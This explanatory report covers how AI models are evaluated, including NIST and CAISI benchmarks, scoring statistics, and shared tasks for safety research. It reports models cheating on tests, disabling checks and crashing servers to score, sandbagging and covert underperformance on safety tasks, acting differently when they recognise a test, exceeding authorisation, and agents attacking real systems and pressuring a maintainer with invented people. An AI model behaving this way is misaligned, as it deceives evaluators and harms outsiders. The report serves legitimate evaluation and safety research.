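This could spare NIST the expense of collecting test data. A laboratory that already has thousands of expert-labelled images could turn them into a test without having to run the test itself. Keeping the data secret also prevents contamination, in which test items leak into a model's training data. But data providers will lose interest if no leading models take part, and developers have little reason to submit a model until there are enough worthwhile tests.

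NIST's *AITE Overview* describes the three tests AITE started with, each of which gives the model text and images. The first concerns quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that can trap single electrons and may be useful in quantum computers. Engineers have to adjust the dots' control voltages largely by trial and error. The second test concerns the reference data that laboratories use to check genetic tests, and the third, emergencies on video.

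NIST's *AITE Test Results* gives scores for just one system, an open-source model from autumn 2025 labeled "Example Model 1". Lower scores are better on all three tests.

| Test | What the model has to do | Test items | Score (95 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | Judge whether an image of electrical measurements indicates no dot, one or two | 641 | Mean squared error 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) |
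| Genomics | Decide whether a list of genetic variants matches an image of part of a genome | 10,000 | Average error rate 0.56 (0.55 to 0.57) |
| Video events | Decide whether three frames from a video show a public safety event | 3,000 | Detection cost 0.069 (0.031 to 0.104) |

Example Model 1 did very badly at genomics. Its score is the average of two error rates, one for wrongly accepting lists and one for wrongly rejecting them. A model that ignored the image and always accepted would have error rates of 1 and 0, for an average of 0.50. Example Model 1 scored higher, which is worse, and with 10,000 items the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. It may have misinterpreted the images or the question.

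Example Model 1 may also have done worse than guessing on quantum dots. A model that always gave each of the three answers a probability of one third would score 0.22, which is better than Example Model 1's 0.27, if each image has one correct answer and NIST averages the squared error over the three probabilities, as is usual. The video score is harder to judge because it weights the two kinds of error differently and the upper end of its interval is more than three times the lower.

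These results at least suggest that the tests are hard enough to be informative, although a frontier model might do far better. Testing opened in August 2026, but NIST's results page lists no other model.

NIST plans to expand AITE in four phases. In the current phase, it will accept very few more tests and models while it works out its procedures. The second phase will add more kinds of tasks, the third will add tests and models in large numbers, and the fourth will continue that growth indefinitely. NIST eventually wants hundreds of tests and full automation, but it gives no dates, because the pace depends on its capacity and how many people take part. It will test models in the order they arrive.

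The road map also provides for a public leaderboard that lists each model's name, its scores and their uncertainty. That would be more open than ARIA, which does not name the applications in its trees, but it would also expose developers to public failure, as the face tests do. Face recognition vendors accept that risk because customers check NIST's results before buying. Few customers will choose a general-purpose model for its skill with quantum dots, so AITE will need tests that matter to more customers.

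NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* warns against generalising from the first few tests to new data and tasks, though NIST hopes some generalisation will be possible once there are many more tests. The caution is justified, because TrojAI's detectors often failed on models from another round. Generalising is less of a problem in face recognition, because NIST tests the software on visa and border photographs much like the ones many buyers use. A frontier model has thousands of uses, and a good score on three of them would be weak evidence about the rest.

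## Can scores on frontier models be trusted?

Scores on frontier models can reveal large differences in ability if the questions are new, the test is hard enough and someone has checked how the model got its answers. Small differences in score often come from the test's settings. Scores for safe behaviour are less reliable because human and automatic judges often disagree, and a model may act differently when it recognises a test.

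Speech researchers also had to deal with leaked sentences and small samples, but a speech recogniser could not search the internet for the transcript. Many tests now evaluate agents, which are AI systems that use tools such as a command line to carry out a task in many steps. An agent can use the same tools to get a good score without doing the task.

### Finding the answer instead of working it out

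Contamination can occur during testing as well as training. An agent may find the answers online or in the test's own files, even if the questions are newer than the model.

In 2025 CAISI searched the records of its past tests for cheating. A language model read the transcripts, and people confirmed each case in which cheating had succeeded. Hamin and Edelman, who wrote up the results, give these rates:

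| Test | What the model should do | What some models did | Share of runs solved this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Find a secret string by breaking into a practice system | Found the string or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a real bug in open-source software | Looked up a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a real bug in open-source software | Disabled checks or wrote code that suited only the tests | 0.2% |
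| CVE-Bench, CAISI's own version | Attack a server through a particular flaw | Crashed the server by other means | 4.8% |

In one CVE-Bench task, GPT-4o was supposed to write a request that would trap the server in an endless loop. CAISI reports that the model instead kept sending random data until the server stopped responding and the scoring program recorded a success. On Cybench, agents found an answer that CAISI had accidentally left in a configuration file.

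The true rates may be higher, since the search could have missed some cases. Rates of 0.1 to 0.3 percent would rarely change a ranking, but a rate of 4.8 percent could. Failed attempts were much more common. All 14 models in one of CAISI's comparisons tried to guess a secret string on at least one Cybench task, but no guess was right.

Newer models also try to cheat. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, reports attempts by every model it checked. The rates ranged from 7.8 percent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. These figures count attempts and CAISI's count successes, so they do not show that cheating has increased. UK AISI's staff read transcripts by hand before publishing a capability score, and they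 know of no successful cheating in the published results. But cheating significantly affected a test that METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Asking models whether they cheated does not solve the problem. UK AISI found that models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Reading their written reasoning helps only sometimes. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote none for 87 percent of its cheating actions.

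CAISI recommends closing loopholes, stating the rules clearly in the instructions and reviewing the transcripts. NIST warns that spot checks may miss rare cheating. If a model cheats in 0.3 percent of runs, someone who reads 100 transcripts at random has a 74 percent chance of finding no cheating (0.997¹⁰⁰ = 0.74). Searching every transcript automatically and having people check the suspicious ones is therefore much better than reading a small sample.

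Keeping the questions secret, as NIST's AITE programme does, prevents a model from finding the answers online. It does not stop an agent from crashing a server, so evaluators need to review the transcripts of private tests too.

### When the best models score almost 100 percent

A test is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. This can now happen within about a year. FrontierMath's Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had a top score of about 5 percent in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, as QbitAI (September 2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

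Government testers have the same problem. In July 2026 CAISI published results for five models on three sets of competition mathematics problems, and every score was between 95 and 100 percent. UK AISI has a set of cybersecurity tasks that would take a human expert up to about 12 hours each. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest ones, so AISI could not tell how much longer a task would have to be before the models started to fail.

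The obvious remedy for a test that has become too easy is a harder one, and DARPA's managers chose this when speech recognisers did well on read sentences. But a new test breaks the series of scores, and few people can say how 40 percent on the new test compares with 95 percent on the old one. CAISI uses a statistical method to connect scores from different tests.

### How CAISI puts models on one scale

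The method, item response theory, comes from school examinations, where different students may answer different questions. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance p of a right answer depends only on the difference between them:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The odds of success, p / (1 − p), are then e^(θ − δ). A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. A model tested on both an old test and a new one links the two, so CAISI can add harder tests without starting a new scale. Its overall scale in July 2026 used 15 benchmarks and 35 models.

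CAISI's charts convert ability into points, with 400 points for each tenfold increase in the odds. If one model is d points above another, its odds of solving any given task are higher by this factor:

ratio of odds = 10^(d/400)

A lead of 200 points therefore multiplies the odds by √10, or about 3.2. Suppose a model solves a task half the time, which is odds of 1 to 1. A model 200 points higher would solve it 76 percent of the time, and one 400 points higher 91 percent. If the first model solved the task 90 percent of the time, a model 200 points higher would reach only 97 percent.

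This scale gives each model a single ability, so a model that is excellent at mathematics but poor at programming gets a number in between, which depends on how many tests of each kind CAISI includes. CAISI partly avoids this problem by fitting a separate scale for cybersecurity. The calculation also cannot remove the effect of contamination. If a model has memorised the answers to a public test, its estimated ability will be too high.

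### GLM-5.2 on public and private tests

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) evaluates a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. Z.ai released the model on 16 June 2026 and described its programming ability as roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI tested it on PortBench, a private test of its own in which a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 did significantly worse on this test than Opus 4.6, an older model.

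These are some of the scores, in percent:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (public, programming) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (private, programming) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (public, science) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

On the public science test, GLM-5.2 was level with Opus 4.8. It was 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public programming test and 36 points behind on the private one. Someone who looked only at the public tests would have thought it was much closer to the leading models than it was.

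The scores do not prove that Z.ai trained its model on the public tests. If each score is treated as a chance of success, GPT-5.5's odds were 1.4 times those of GLM-5.2 on SWE-bench Verified and 5 times on PortBench, but Opus 4.8's odds were about 2.2 times those of GLM-5.2 on both tests. Rewriting a whole program is also a different skill from fixing a bug, and GPT-5.5 may be unusually good at it. Because PortBench is private, neither Z.ai nor anyone else outside CAISI can check the questions for mistakes, as the speech laboratories did with NIST's transcripts.

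On the overall scale, CAISI placed GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, which put it about six months behind the American frontier. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable downloadable model when it was released. These broad conclusions rest on many tests, so they are more reliable than a comparison based on any single score.

### How much do tools and computing budgets matter?

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. The wording of the instructions can affect scores more than the choice of model. CAISI used a format that Z.ai recommends for mathematics problems and found that scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. The five models it compared on those problems differed by less than 4 points on any one set.

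Computing budgets can have a much larger effect. Evaluators usually limit the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads and writes during a task. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports how raising this limit changed each model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes 80 percent of the time. For the best models on cybersecurity tasks, the horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours when the limit went from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. No model broke into one simulated network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with a limit below 30 million tokens.

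Newer models gained more from a larger token budget than older ones did, so the trend in time horizons over the previous year was about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A low limit understates both how capable the best models are and how quickly they are improving.

More computing does not always raise a model's score. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. In tests that several governments ran together, one model used up its 2.5 million tokens on 81 percent of the Cybench tasks it failed, but doubling the limit hardly raised its success rate. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often repeated a plan that had already failed. An evaluator has to try several budgets to tell a model that needs a larger one from a model that is stuck.

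Missing tools mattered less in the same exercise. When the evaluators removed either the tool for running Python programs or the one for typing commands, both models could usually do the same work with the remaining tool. Their success rates fell only slightly, although they used many more tokens.

UK AISI now recommends reporting a curve of scores at different budgets. Producing the curve is expensive, and ranking models still requires a common budget limit. Evaluators could publish two rankings, as NIST did for slow and fast speech recognisers. One, at a modest budget, would be for ordinary users, and the other, at a very large budget, would help estimate the worst that a well-funded attacker could do.

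### Do different institutes get the same score?

In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model, Llama 3.1 405B, on the same public questions. They did this for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, a trial meant to examine methods rather than the model. These were the results, in percent:

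| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics, first result | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| GSM8K after correction | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| SQuAD 2.0, reading comprehension | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

On GSM8K, the three teams compared their code and transcripts and found that their scores differed because their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways and allowed different lengths of output. Once the teams removed these differences, their results nearly agreed.

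The gap on SQuAD 2.0 came from the teams' choices rather than a mistake. The American team had let the model reason step by step and had spent longer improving the instructions, and its score was more than 9 points higher than the British team's. The British and American margins of error were only 0.4 and 0.3 points. These margins cover chance variation in the results, but not the much larger effect of how a team chose to run the test.

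Singapore, Japan and the UK led a second exercise, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025). The third exercise, described by Seah and colleagues, tested agents and had two parts.

In the cybersecurity part, the choice of test mattered more than anything else the evaluators varied. One model solved about 67 percent of tasks on the Intercode benchmark and about 10 percent on Cybench. Results also depended on chance. Each model attempted every task ten times, and on about half of the Intercode tasks it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others, so a single attempt would have been a poor guide to what the model could do. The evaluators also caused some failures themselves. The instructions for one task called a file "encrypt.txt"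 when its name was "encrypt.py", which made four of the ten attempts fail.

### Who decides whether an agent behaved safely?

The other part of the exercise tested, in nine languages, whether agents would commit fraud or leak private information. People marked every run as a pass or a fail, and two language models marked the same runs. The models' marks differed from the people's on 15 to 41 percent of the tasks, depending on the model and the language.

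In one task, the user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one. The human judges recognised this as a crime, but the automatic judges treated it as a harmless request. In other cases, an agent started a harmful task, then stopped to ask a question. The human judges counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, while some automatic judges passed it. The automatic judges were usually more lenient than the human judges, but in Mandarin both were stricter.

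People also disagreed with each other, for instance on whether an agent may send a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. Seah and colleagues advise agreeing on such cases before the test. The two agents' average pass rates, about 46 and 23 percent, were far enough apart for a rough comparison, but an error rate like that of the automatic judges could easily reverse the ranking of two models with similar scores.

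The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members met in Seoul in July 2026 and plan further guidance on testing agents, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends checking an automatic judge's marks against human decisions on a representative sample.

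### NIST's guidance on testing and statistics

In January 2026 CAISI published a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmark tests. Its three parts cover choosing a test, running it and reporting the results (CAISI, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). CAISI asks evaluators to write down what they want to measure before they start, to state how uncertain the results are and to avoid claims that go beyond the test. It considers whether to give an agent internet access an especially important decision, because the agent may use it to look up answers (Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*). The guide is voluntary, so its effect will depend on whether developers and their customers adopt it.

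A companion publication on statistics, NIST AI 800-3, followed in February. NIST's *New Report* explains the publication's main distinction, between benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the exact questions in a test, and generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on all similar questions. Asking the same questions many times can make an estimate of benchmark accuracy very precise, but not an estimate of generalized accuracy, because the model might have done better or worse on another set of questions.

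NIST's statisticians analysed 22 models on three benchmarks and found that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A buyer usually cares about generalized accuracy, because they will use the model on questions that aren't in the benchmark.

CAISI's scores on GPQA Diamond show how to check a difference. GPT-5.5 scored 95.5 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 percent, with standard errors of 1.5 and 2.0 points. If we treat the results as independent:

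Z = (95.5 − 91.4) / √(1.5² + 2.0²) = 1.64

This is below 1.96, so the difference is not significant at the 5 percent level. Comparing the models question by question, as Gillick and Cox recommended for speech recognisers, could give a clearer answer, but it requires each model's result on each question.

An average score can also hide how consistent a model is. On two sets of reasoning problems, the models scored about 83 percent on average. On one set, they tended to get a given question right every time or wrong every time. On the other, they were more likely to get the same question right once and wrong the next time. Someone who needs dependable answers would prefer the first pattern, because they could at least learn which questions the model cannot handle.

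### What happens when evaluators reuse a test?

Reusing questions can inflate a score even when the model stays the same. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 sets of instructions on the same 200 questions, and the model's true success rate is 50 percent with every set. Each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If the 20 scores vary independently, the best will be about 57 percent on average. The extra 7 points are luck and would disappear on new questions.

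NAAIMES calls tuning on the questions used for the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It recommends the old division of the data with new proportions, in which an evaluator looks closely at two to five questions, uses 70 to 80 percent for tuning and keeps 20 to 30 percent for the final score. That works for a large test, but Cybench has only 40 tasks, so 8 to 12 would remain for the final score and a single task would change it by at least 8 percentage points.

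There is less evidence on how much repeated testing inflates scores on frontier models. NIST's check with reserve models in TrojAI found no inflation, but the teams could not see the hidden models. CAISI tests American companies' models by sending questions over the internet to the companies' own services. A company could keep the questions and train its next model on them unless an agreement or technical safeguard prevents it. CAISI avoided this risk with GLM-5.2 by running the model on its own servers. For other models, it will need a steady supply of new questions.

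### Do models recognise that they are being tested?

A model may notice that its surroundings are artificial, for example because a website lacks ordinary features. In the English part of the joint exercise on agents, Seah and colleagues found at least two runs of one model and five of the other in which the agent seemed to realise this. One agent applied for a social security number under an invented identity, then advised the user to use "such simulations" responsibly.

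In that case, the suspicion may have made the agent look more dangerous than it would be in real use, since it might have refused if it had believed the application was real. The opposite error is more worrying, because a model that follows the rules only when it suspects a test could pass every safety test and then misbehave with real users.

Counting the runs in which a model mentions a test gives only a minimum for how often it recognises one. NAAIMES warns that a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it, and that measuring this is still an open research problem. More realistic tools and tasks should make tests harder to recognise, and evaluators can report any suspicions the model does express. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has urged NIST to develop better methods. For now, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than a solved task, since a model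 might behave well only because it thinks it is being watched but cannot solve a hard problem by pretending.

### When a test reaches real people

Realistic tests can also put outsiders at risk. In July 2026 UK AISI tested seven models' ability to break into simulated networks, in 122 runs. It gave the models internet access so that they could download tools, and turned off the developers' filters against misuse. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of these runs. Nine of the 10 were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

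In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI noticed the unusual network traffic on 28 July, three days after the agents' activity began, and stopped all the runs within about an hour. It found no resulting harm.

Mistakes in the instructions made some runs seem impossible to complete legitimately, which may have led the agents to try other methods. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed. UK AISI does not know to what extent the agents believed the people they contacted were real.

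Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four similar incidents. Its models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real systems. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Evaluators who tell a model that a test is harmless therefore still have to make sure that it is.

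UK AISI is now restricting which sites agents can reach in these tests and building monitors that can block an action during a test. It also plans to check that each task has a legitimate solution. Tighter limits on internet access should also reduce cheating, but they make it harder to measure what an attacker with full access could do. The organiser of a shared task on dangerous abilities would also have to decide where the tests run. It could check every team's containment or run all the systems on its own isolated servers, as NIST did in TrojAI.

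## Which safety problems can be made into a shared task?

Shared tasks work best for finding hidden behaviour that the organiser has planted in a model and for reducing failures that tests can already detect. They work less well for judging safety research, because experts often disagree about the right answer. There is no safe test for some of the gravest risks, so a competition on those risks can only use substitutes.

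### Four conditions

The organiser of a shared task needs to know the right answer. Speech researchers had transcripts, and the organisers of TrojAI and the AI Cyber Challenge planted the flaws themselves. But nobody knows whether a well-behaved model would still behave well if it were much more capable.

The metric must also be hard to raise without solving the problem. NIST's ARIA pilot, for example, also counted needless refusals against a chatbot.

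Developers can train their models on old test items, so it must be practical to keep making new ones. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) estimate in *TasteVal* that each of their eight tasks, which test how well models plan experiments, took about 30 hours to design and build. They keep the tasks secret. They also chose tasks on which the best possible score is far above an expert's, so that the tasks stay useful as models improve.

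Finally, the results have to carry over to the systems people use. TrojAI's detectors often failed when they were tested on models from another round.

### When a higher score is bad news

UK AISI spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

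A government needs to know how well a model can carry out attacks, but it should not offer a prize for a higher score, because it would be paying developers to build better attackers. A developer may even prefer a low score if a high one could delay the model's release. The evaluator therefore has to work hard to get the model's best performance, whereas in the speech tests the competitors did that themselves.

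A competition makes more sense for a safeguard, because the public benefits if teams raise the score. Sometimes the organiser can use the scoring to direct work on a dangerous skill towards a safeguard. The AI Cyber Challenge needed programs that could crash software, but it gave more points for repairs.

### Looking for planted behaviour

In an auditing exercise, someone trains a model to have a hidden goal or habit, and auditors try to find out what it is. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or invented documents describing it, then trained the model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. The 56 models cover every combination of behaviour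 and training methods.

The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It talked to a model and then made ten guesses about that model's hidden behaviour. Another language model judged whether any guess was right. The agent audited each model 16 times with each set of tools.

| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A tool that pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
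| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Many prompts, with the first words of each answer already written | 51.6% |
| Many prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many prompts that make the model continue raw text | 58.0% |

A helper model wrote the varied prompts for the three most successful tools. When the agent had to write the prompts one at a time, the same techniques worked no better than ordinary chat.

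Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. With the raw-text tool, the agent succeeded in 86.6 percent of audits of models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing. The tool helped much less on models trained on conversations, and hardly at all after the stronger training. A contest using only the easier models would have made auditing look almost solved.

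AuditBench's scoring does not count false alarms, because every model has something to find. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) included models with nothing to find in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test, which could lead a government to think a dangerous model is safe. In their main game, a red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and a blue team had to say which ones.

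To prove that the sandbagging was real, the red team had to show that a sandbagging model scored at least 10 percentage points higher on one of the tests when given a secret password. The difference had to be statistically significant on McNemar's test, which speech researchers had used decades earlier. The red team could also give the models that weren't sandbagging odd habits, such as using double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

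To win, the blue team had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90 percent to each model that was sandbagging and no more than 50 percent to each model that was not, with evidence that a referee could follow. The team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly and wrongly flagged all three that were not sandbagging. After another 80 hours, in which it was allowed to train the models, it classified two correctly, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin.

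One team and five models are too few to estimate a success rate. In the game, though, training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer restored its full performance. The same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, so it is better for measuring what a model can do than for detecting sandbagging.

Auditing exercises meet most of the conditions for a shared task. The organiser knows the answers and can train new models for each round, and many teams can examine the same models. It is less clear whether the results carry over to behaviour that develops by accident, which may differ from planted behaviour. Taylor and colleagues think a model that learned to sandbag on its own might be easier to catch if it reasoned about its plan in writing, or harder if it adapted to resist the auditors.

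### Reducing failures that tests can detect

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten failures that public benchmarks already measure. The failures include deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

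Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, apply it to a small open model for about 30 minutes, and send the model to a separate program for scoring on three to five benchmarks. The agents knew which benchmarks these were but never saw the test questions. For each benchmark, the program calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

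share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

It then took the geometric mean of these shares. Suppose a method closes 80 percent of the gap on one benchmark and 5 percent on another. The ordinary average would be 42.5 percent, but the geometric mean is √(0.80 × 0.05), or 20 percent, so an agent gains little by concentrating on one benchmark. The program also rejected any method that significantly lowered the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or instruction following.

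For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents did not know about. This is good evidence that the methods reduced the failures themselves. In a separate experiment, agents that optimised for only one benchmark found methods that did not generalise. An organiser should therefore score a safeguard on several different tests and keep at least one secret.

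The agents also beat 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had up to eight hours each to develop an idea. The researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, and on all seven the agents' best method closed more of the gap than the best human idea. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts, so luck probably raised it. Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct comparison, but they see it as support for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods and people refine them.

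This resembled a small DARPA campaign with AI agents as the competitors. The agents read one another's results on a shared forum, and each had to write up its method before seeing the score. In a test on sycophancy, the agents closed 23.3 percent of the gap with the forum and 17.1 percent without it. The researchers ran each version only once, but the result fits the view that competitors improve faster when they have to explain their methods to each other.

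Like some human competitors, the agents also cheated, in 39 of 1,601 attempts by Chen and colleagues' count. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

Most of the models in these experiments were far smaller than a frontier model, and nobody checked whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. In a trial closer to commercial practice, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. That version scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. However, Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that audit, which gave its version an advantage.

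### Judging research without an answer key

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can help decide which safety research is worth doing. The answer key was the preferences of experienced researchers. Ten safety researchers rated proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their ratings.

Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of other researchers only 53 percent of the time. After the discussions, agreement was 68 percent among judgements in which the researcher was strongly confident. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals that a researcher had rated at least two points apart on a five-point scale, and limited how often a proposal could appear. They estimate that another researcher would agree 77 percent of the time on the remaining 92 pairs.

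The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of the pairs, and the worst on about 41 percent. The margin of error is roughly 10 points, so even Fable 5's score is barely distinguishable from guessing. Baig and colleagues report that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of agents. Comparing the models with people's 77 percent is a little unfair, because the researchers behind that figure had discussed the proposals with a partner, while the models judged alone.

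The test also took a lot of work for its size. The researchers' schedule implies about 90 hours, or nearly an hour for each usable pair. And a model loses points when it is right and the experts are wrong, just as a search engine does when it finds a relevant document that the assessors missed.

Models do much better when the answer key comes from an experiment. In TasteVal, a model decides which experiments to run, a separate coding agent carries them out, and the score depends on how well the resulting system works. Jaffe and Sherburn compare the model with the best of at least two human experts on each task:

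compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed / computing time the model needed for the same score

If the expert needed 20 hours on a graphics chip and the model needed 10, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37, so it used computing time more efficiently than the experts. This result is compatible with TASTE, because most of TasteVal's tasks concern building better AI systems and all of them give quick feedback. It suggests that organisers should prefer research questions that an experiment can settle.

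*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses later publications as an answer key. It gives models the research literature up to 2025 and compares their proposals with papers published in 2026. This is much cheaper than paying experts to rate proposals, but the papers only show what researchers chose to do, which may not have been the most valuable work.

### Predicting when a model will fail

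People could use an unreliable model more safely if they knew in advance which tasks it would get wrong. *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, organised by Stanford University's AI Measurement Science (AIMS) group and open from September to November 2026, asks teams to write programs that forecast whether an AI system will answer a question correctly. Each program receives the question and a description of the system, but cannot run the system on the question. The organisers score each entry on up to 1,000 recorded answers that they have never released. As in DARPA's programmes, the leading teams must disclose their methods; only teams that publish their code can appear in the final top ten.

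The organisers use the Brier score, the average squared error that NIST also used for its detectors of AI-written text. Here a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.9 costs 0.01 if the system is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. A program that always forecasts 0.5 scores 0.25, but beating that is not much of an achievement. Suppose the system answers 80 percent of the questions correctly. A program that knows only this average, and forecasts 0.8 every time, scores:

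0.8 × (0.8 − 1)² + 0.2 × (0.8 − 0)² = 0.16

Suppose another program can divide the questions into an easy half, where the system is right 95 percent of the time, and a hard half, where it is right 65 percent of the time. This split would be valuable to a user, but it only improves the score to 0.14.

Answer keys and new test items are easy to produce here, because every new evaluation of a model records more answers. The competition is about correct answers rather than safety, but an organiser could ask teams to predict whether an agent will break a rule. The Brier score would be a poor metric for this task. If agents broke the rule in 1 percent of runs, a program that always forecast 0.01 would get a nearly perfect score of 0.0099 without identifying any of those runs. ROC-AUC, which TrojAI adopted, would be better because it measures whether the program gives higher probabilities to runs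 that break the rule than to runs that don't.

### Can a safety score survive competition?

The main objection is that the most important safety problems fail the first condition. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much of the work of making AI safe consists of fuzzy tasks, on which neither people nor AI systems can reliably spot mistakes. Even without trying to deceive anyone, AI agents could produce convincing safety research that contains a critical error, leading developers to wrongly believe that their next model was safe.

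Chen and colleagues accept part of this. Their agents have nothing to optimise if a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. Some failures may appear only when an agent works for days, so testing for them is slow. Chen and colleagues worry that safety will therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

Competition could make matters worse if companies improve the scores they advertise and neglect everything else. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* introduced the model of that name as the company's most aligned. An incident involving the AI company Hugging Face had prompted OpenAI to build a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it is authorised to do. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authorisation 48 percent of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

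Yet OpenAI's researchers also found a new problem in GPT-6 Astra, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. The model completed about 10 percent of the items on a hidden checklist when programming tasks were presented as safety research, and about 16 percent when matching tasks were presented as work on capabilities. It may have treated the safety tasks as suspicious and underperformed instead of refusing openly. Nothing suggests that optimising the other test caused this, but a score of zero on one kind of misbehaviour had not ruled out another. AI agents used as competitors in a safety contest might underperform in the same way.

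Old tests may become less informative even if nobody games them. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz expects such tests to become more misleading over time and concludes that similar scores mean developers are losing ground.

*Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong that supports safety benchmarks, agrees that it is hard to score whether a safety technique will still work on smarter models. But it argues that AI could take over the problems that have a clear score, such as auditing games and resistance to jailbreaks, leaving researchers more time for the rest. Developers already have plenty of benchmarks for speeding up capabilities research, so refusing to build them for safety would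 let safety fall further behind.

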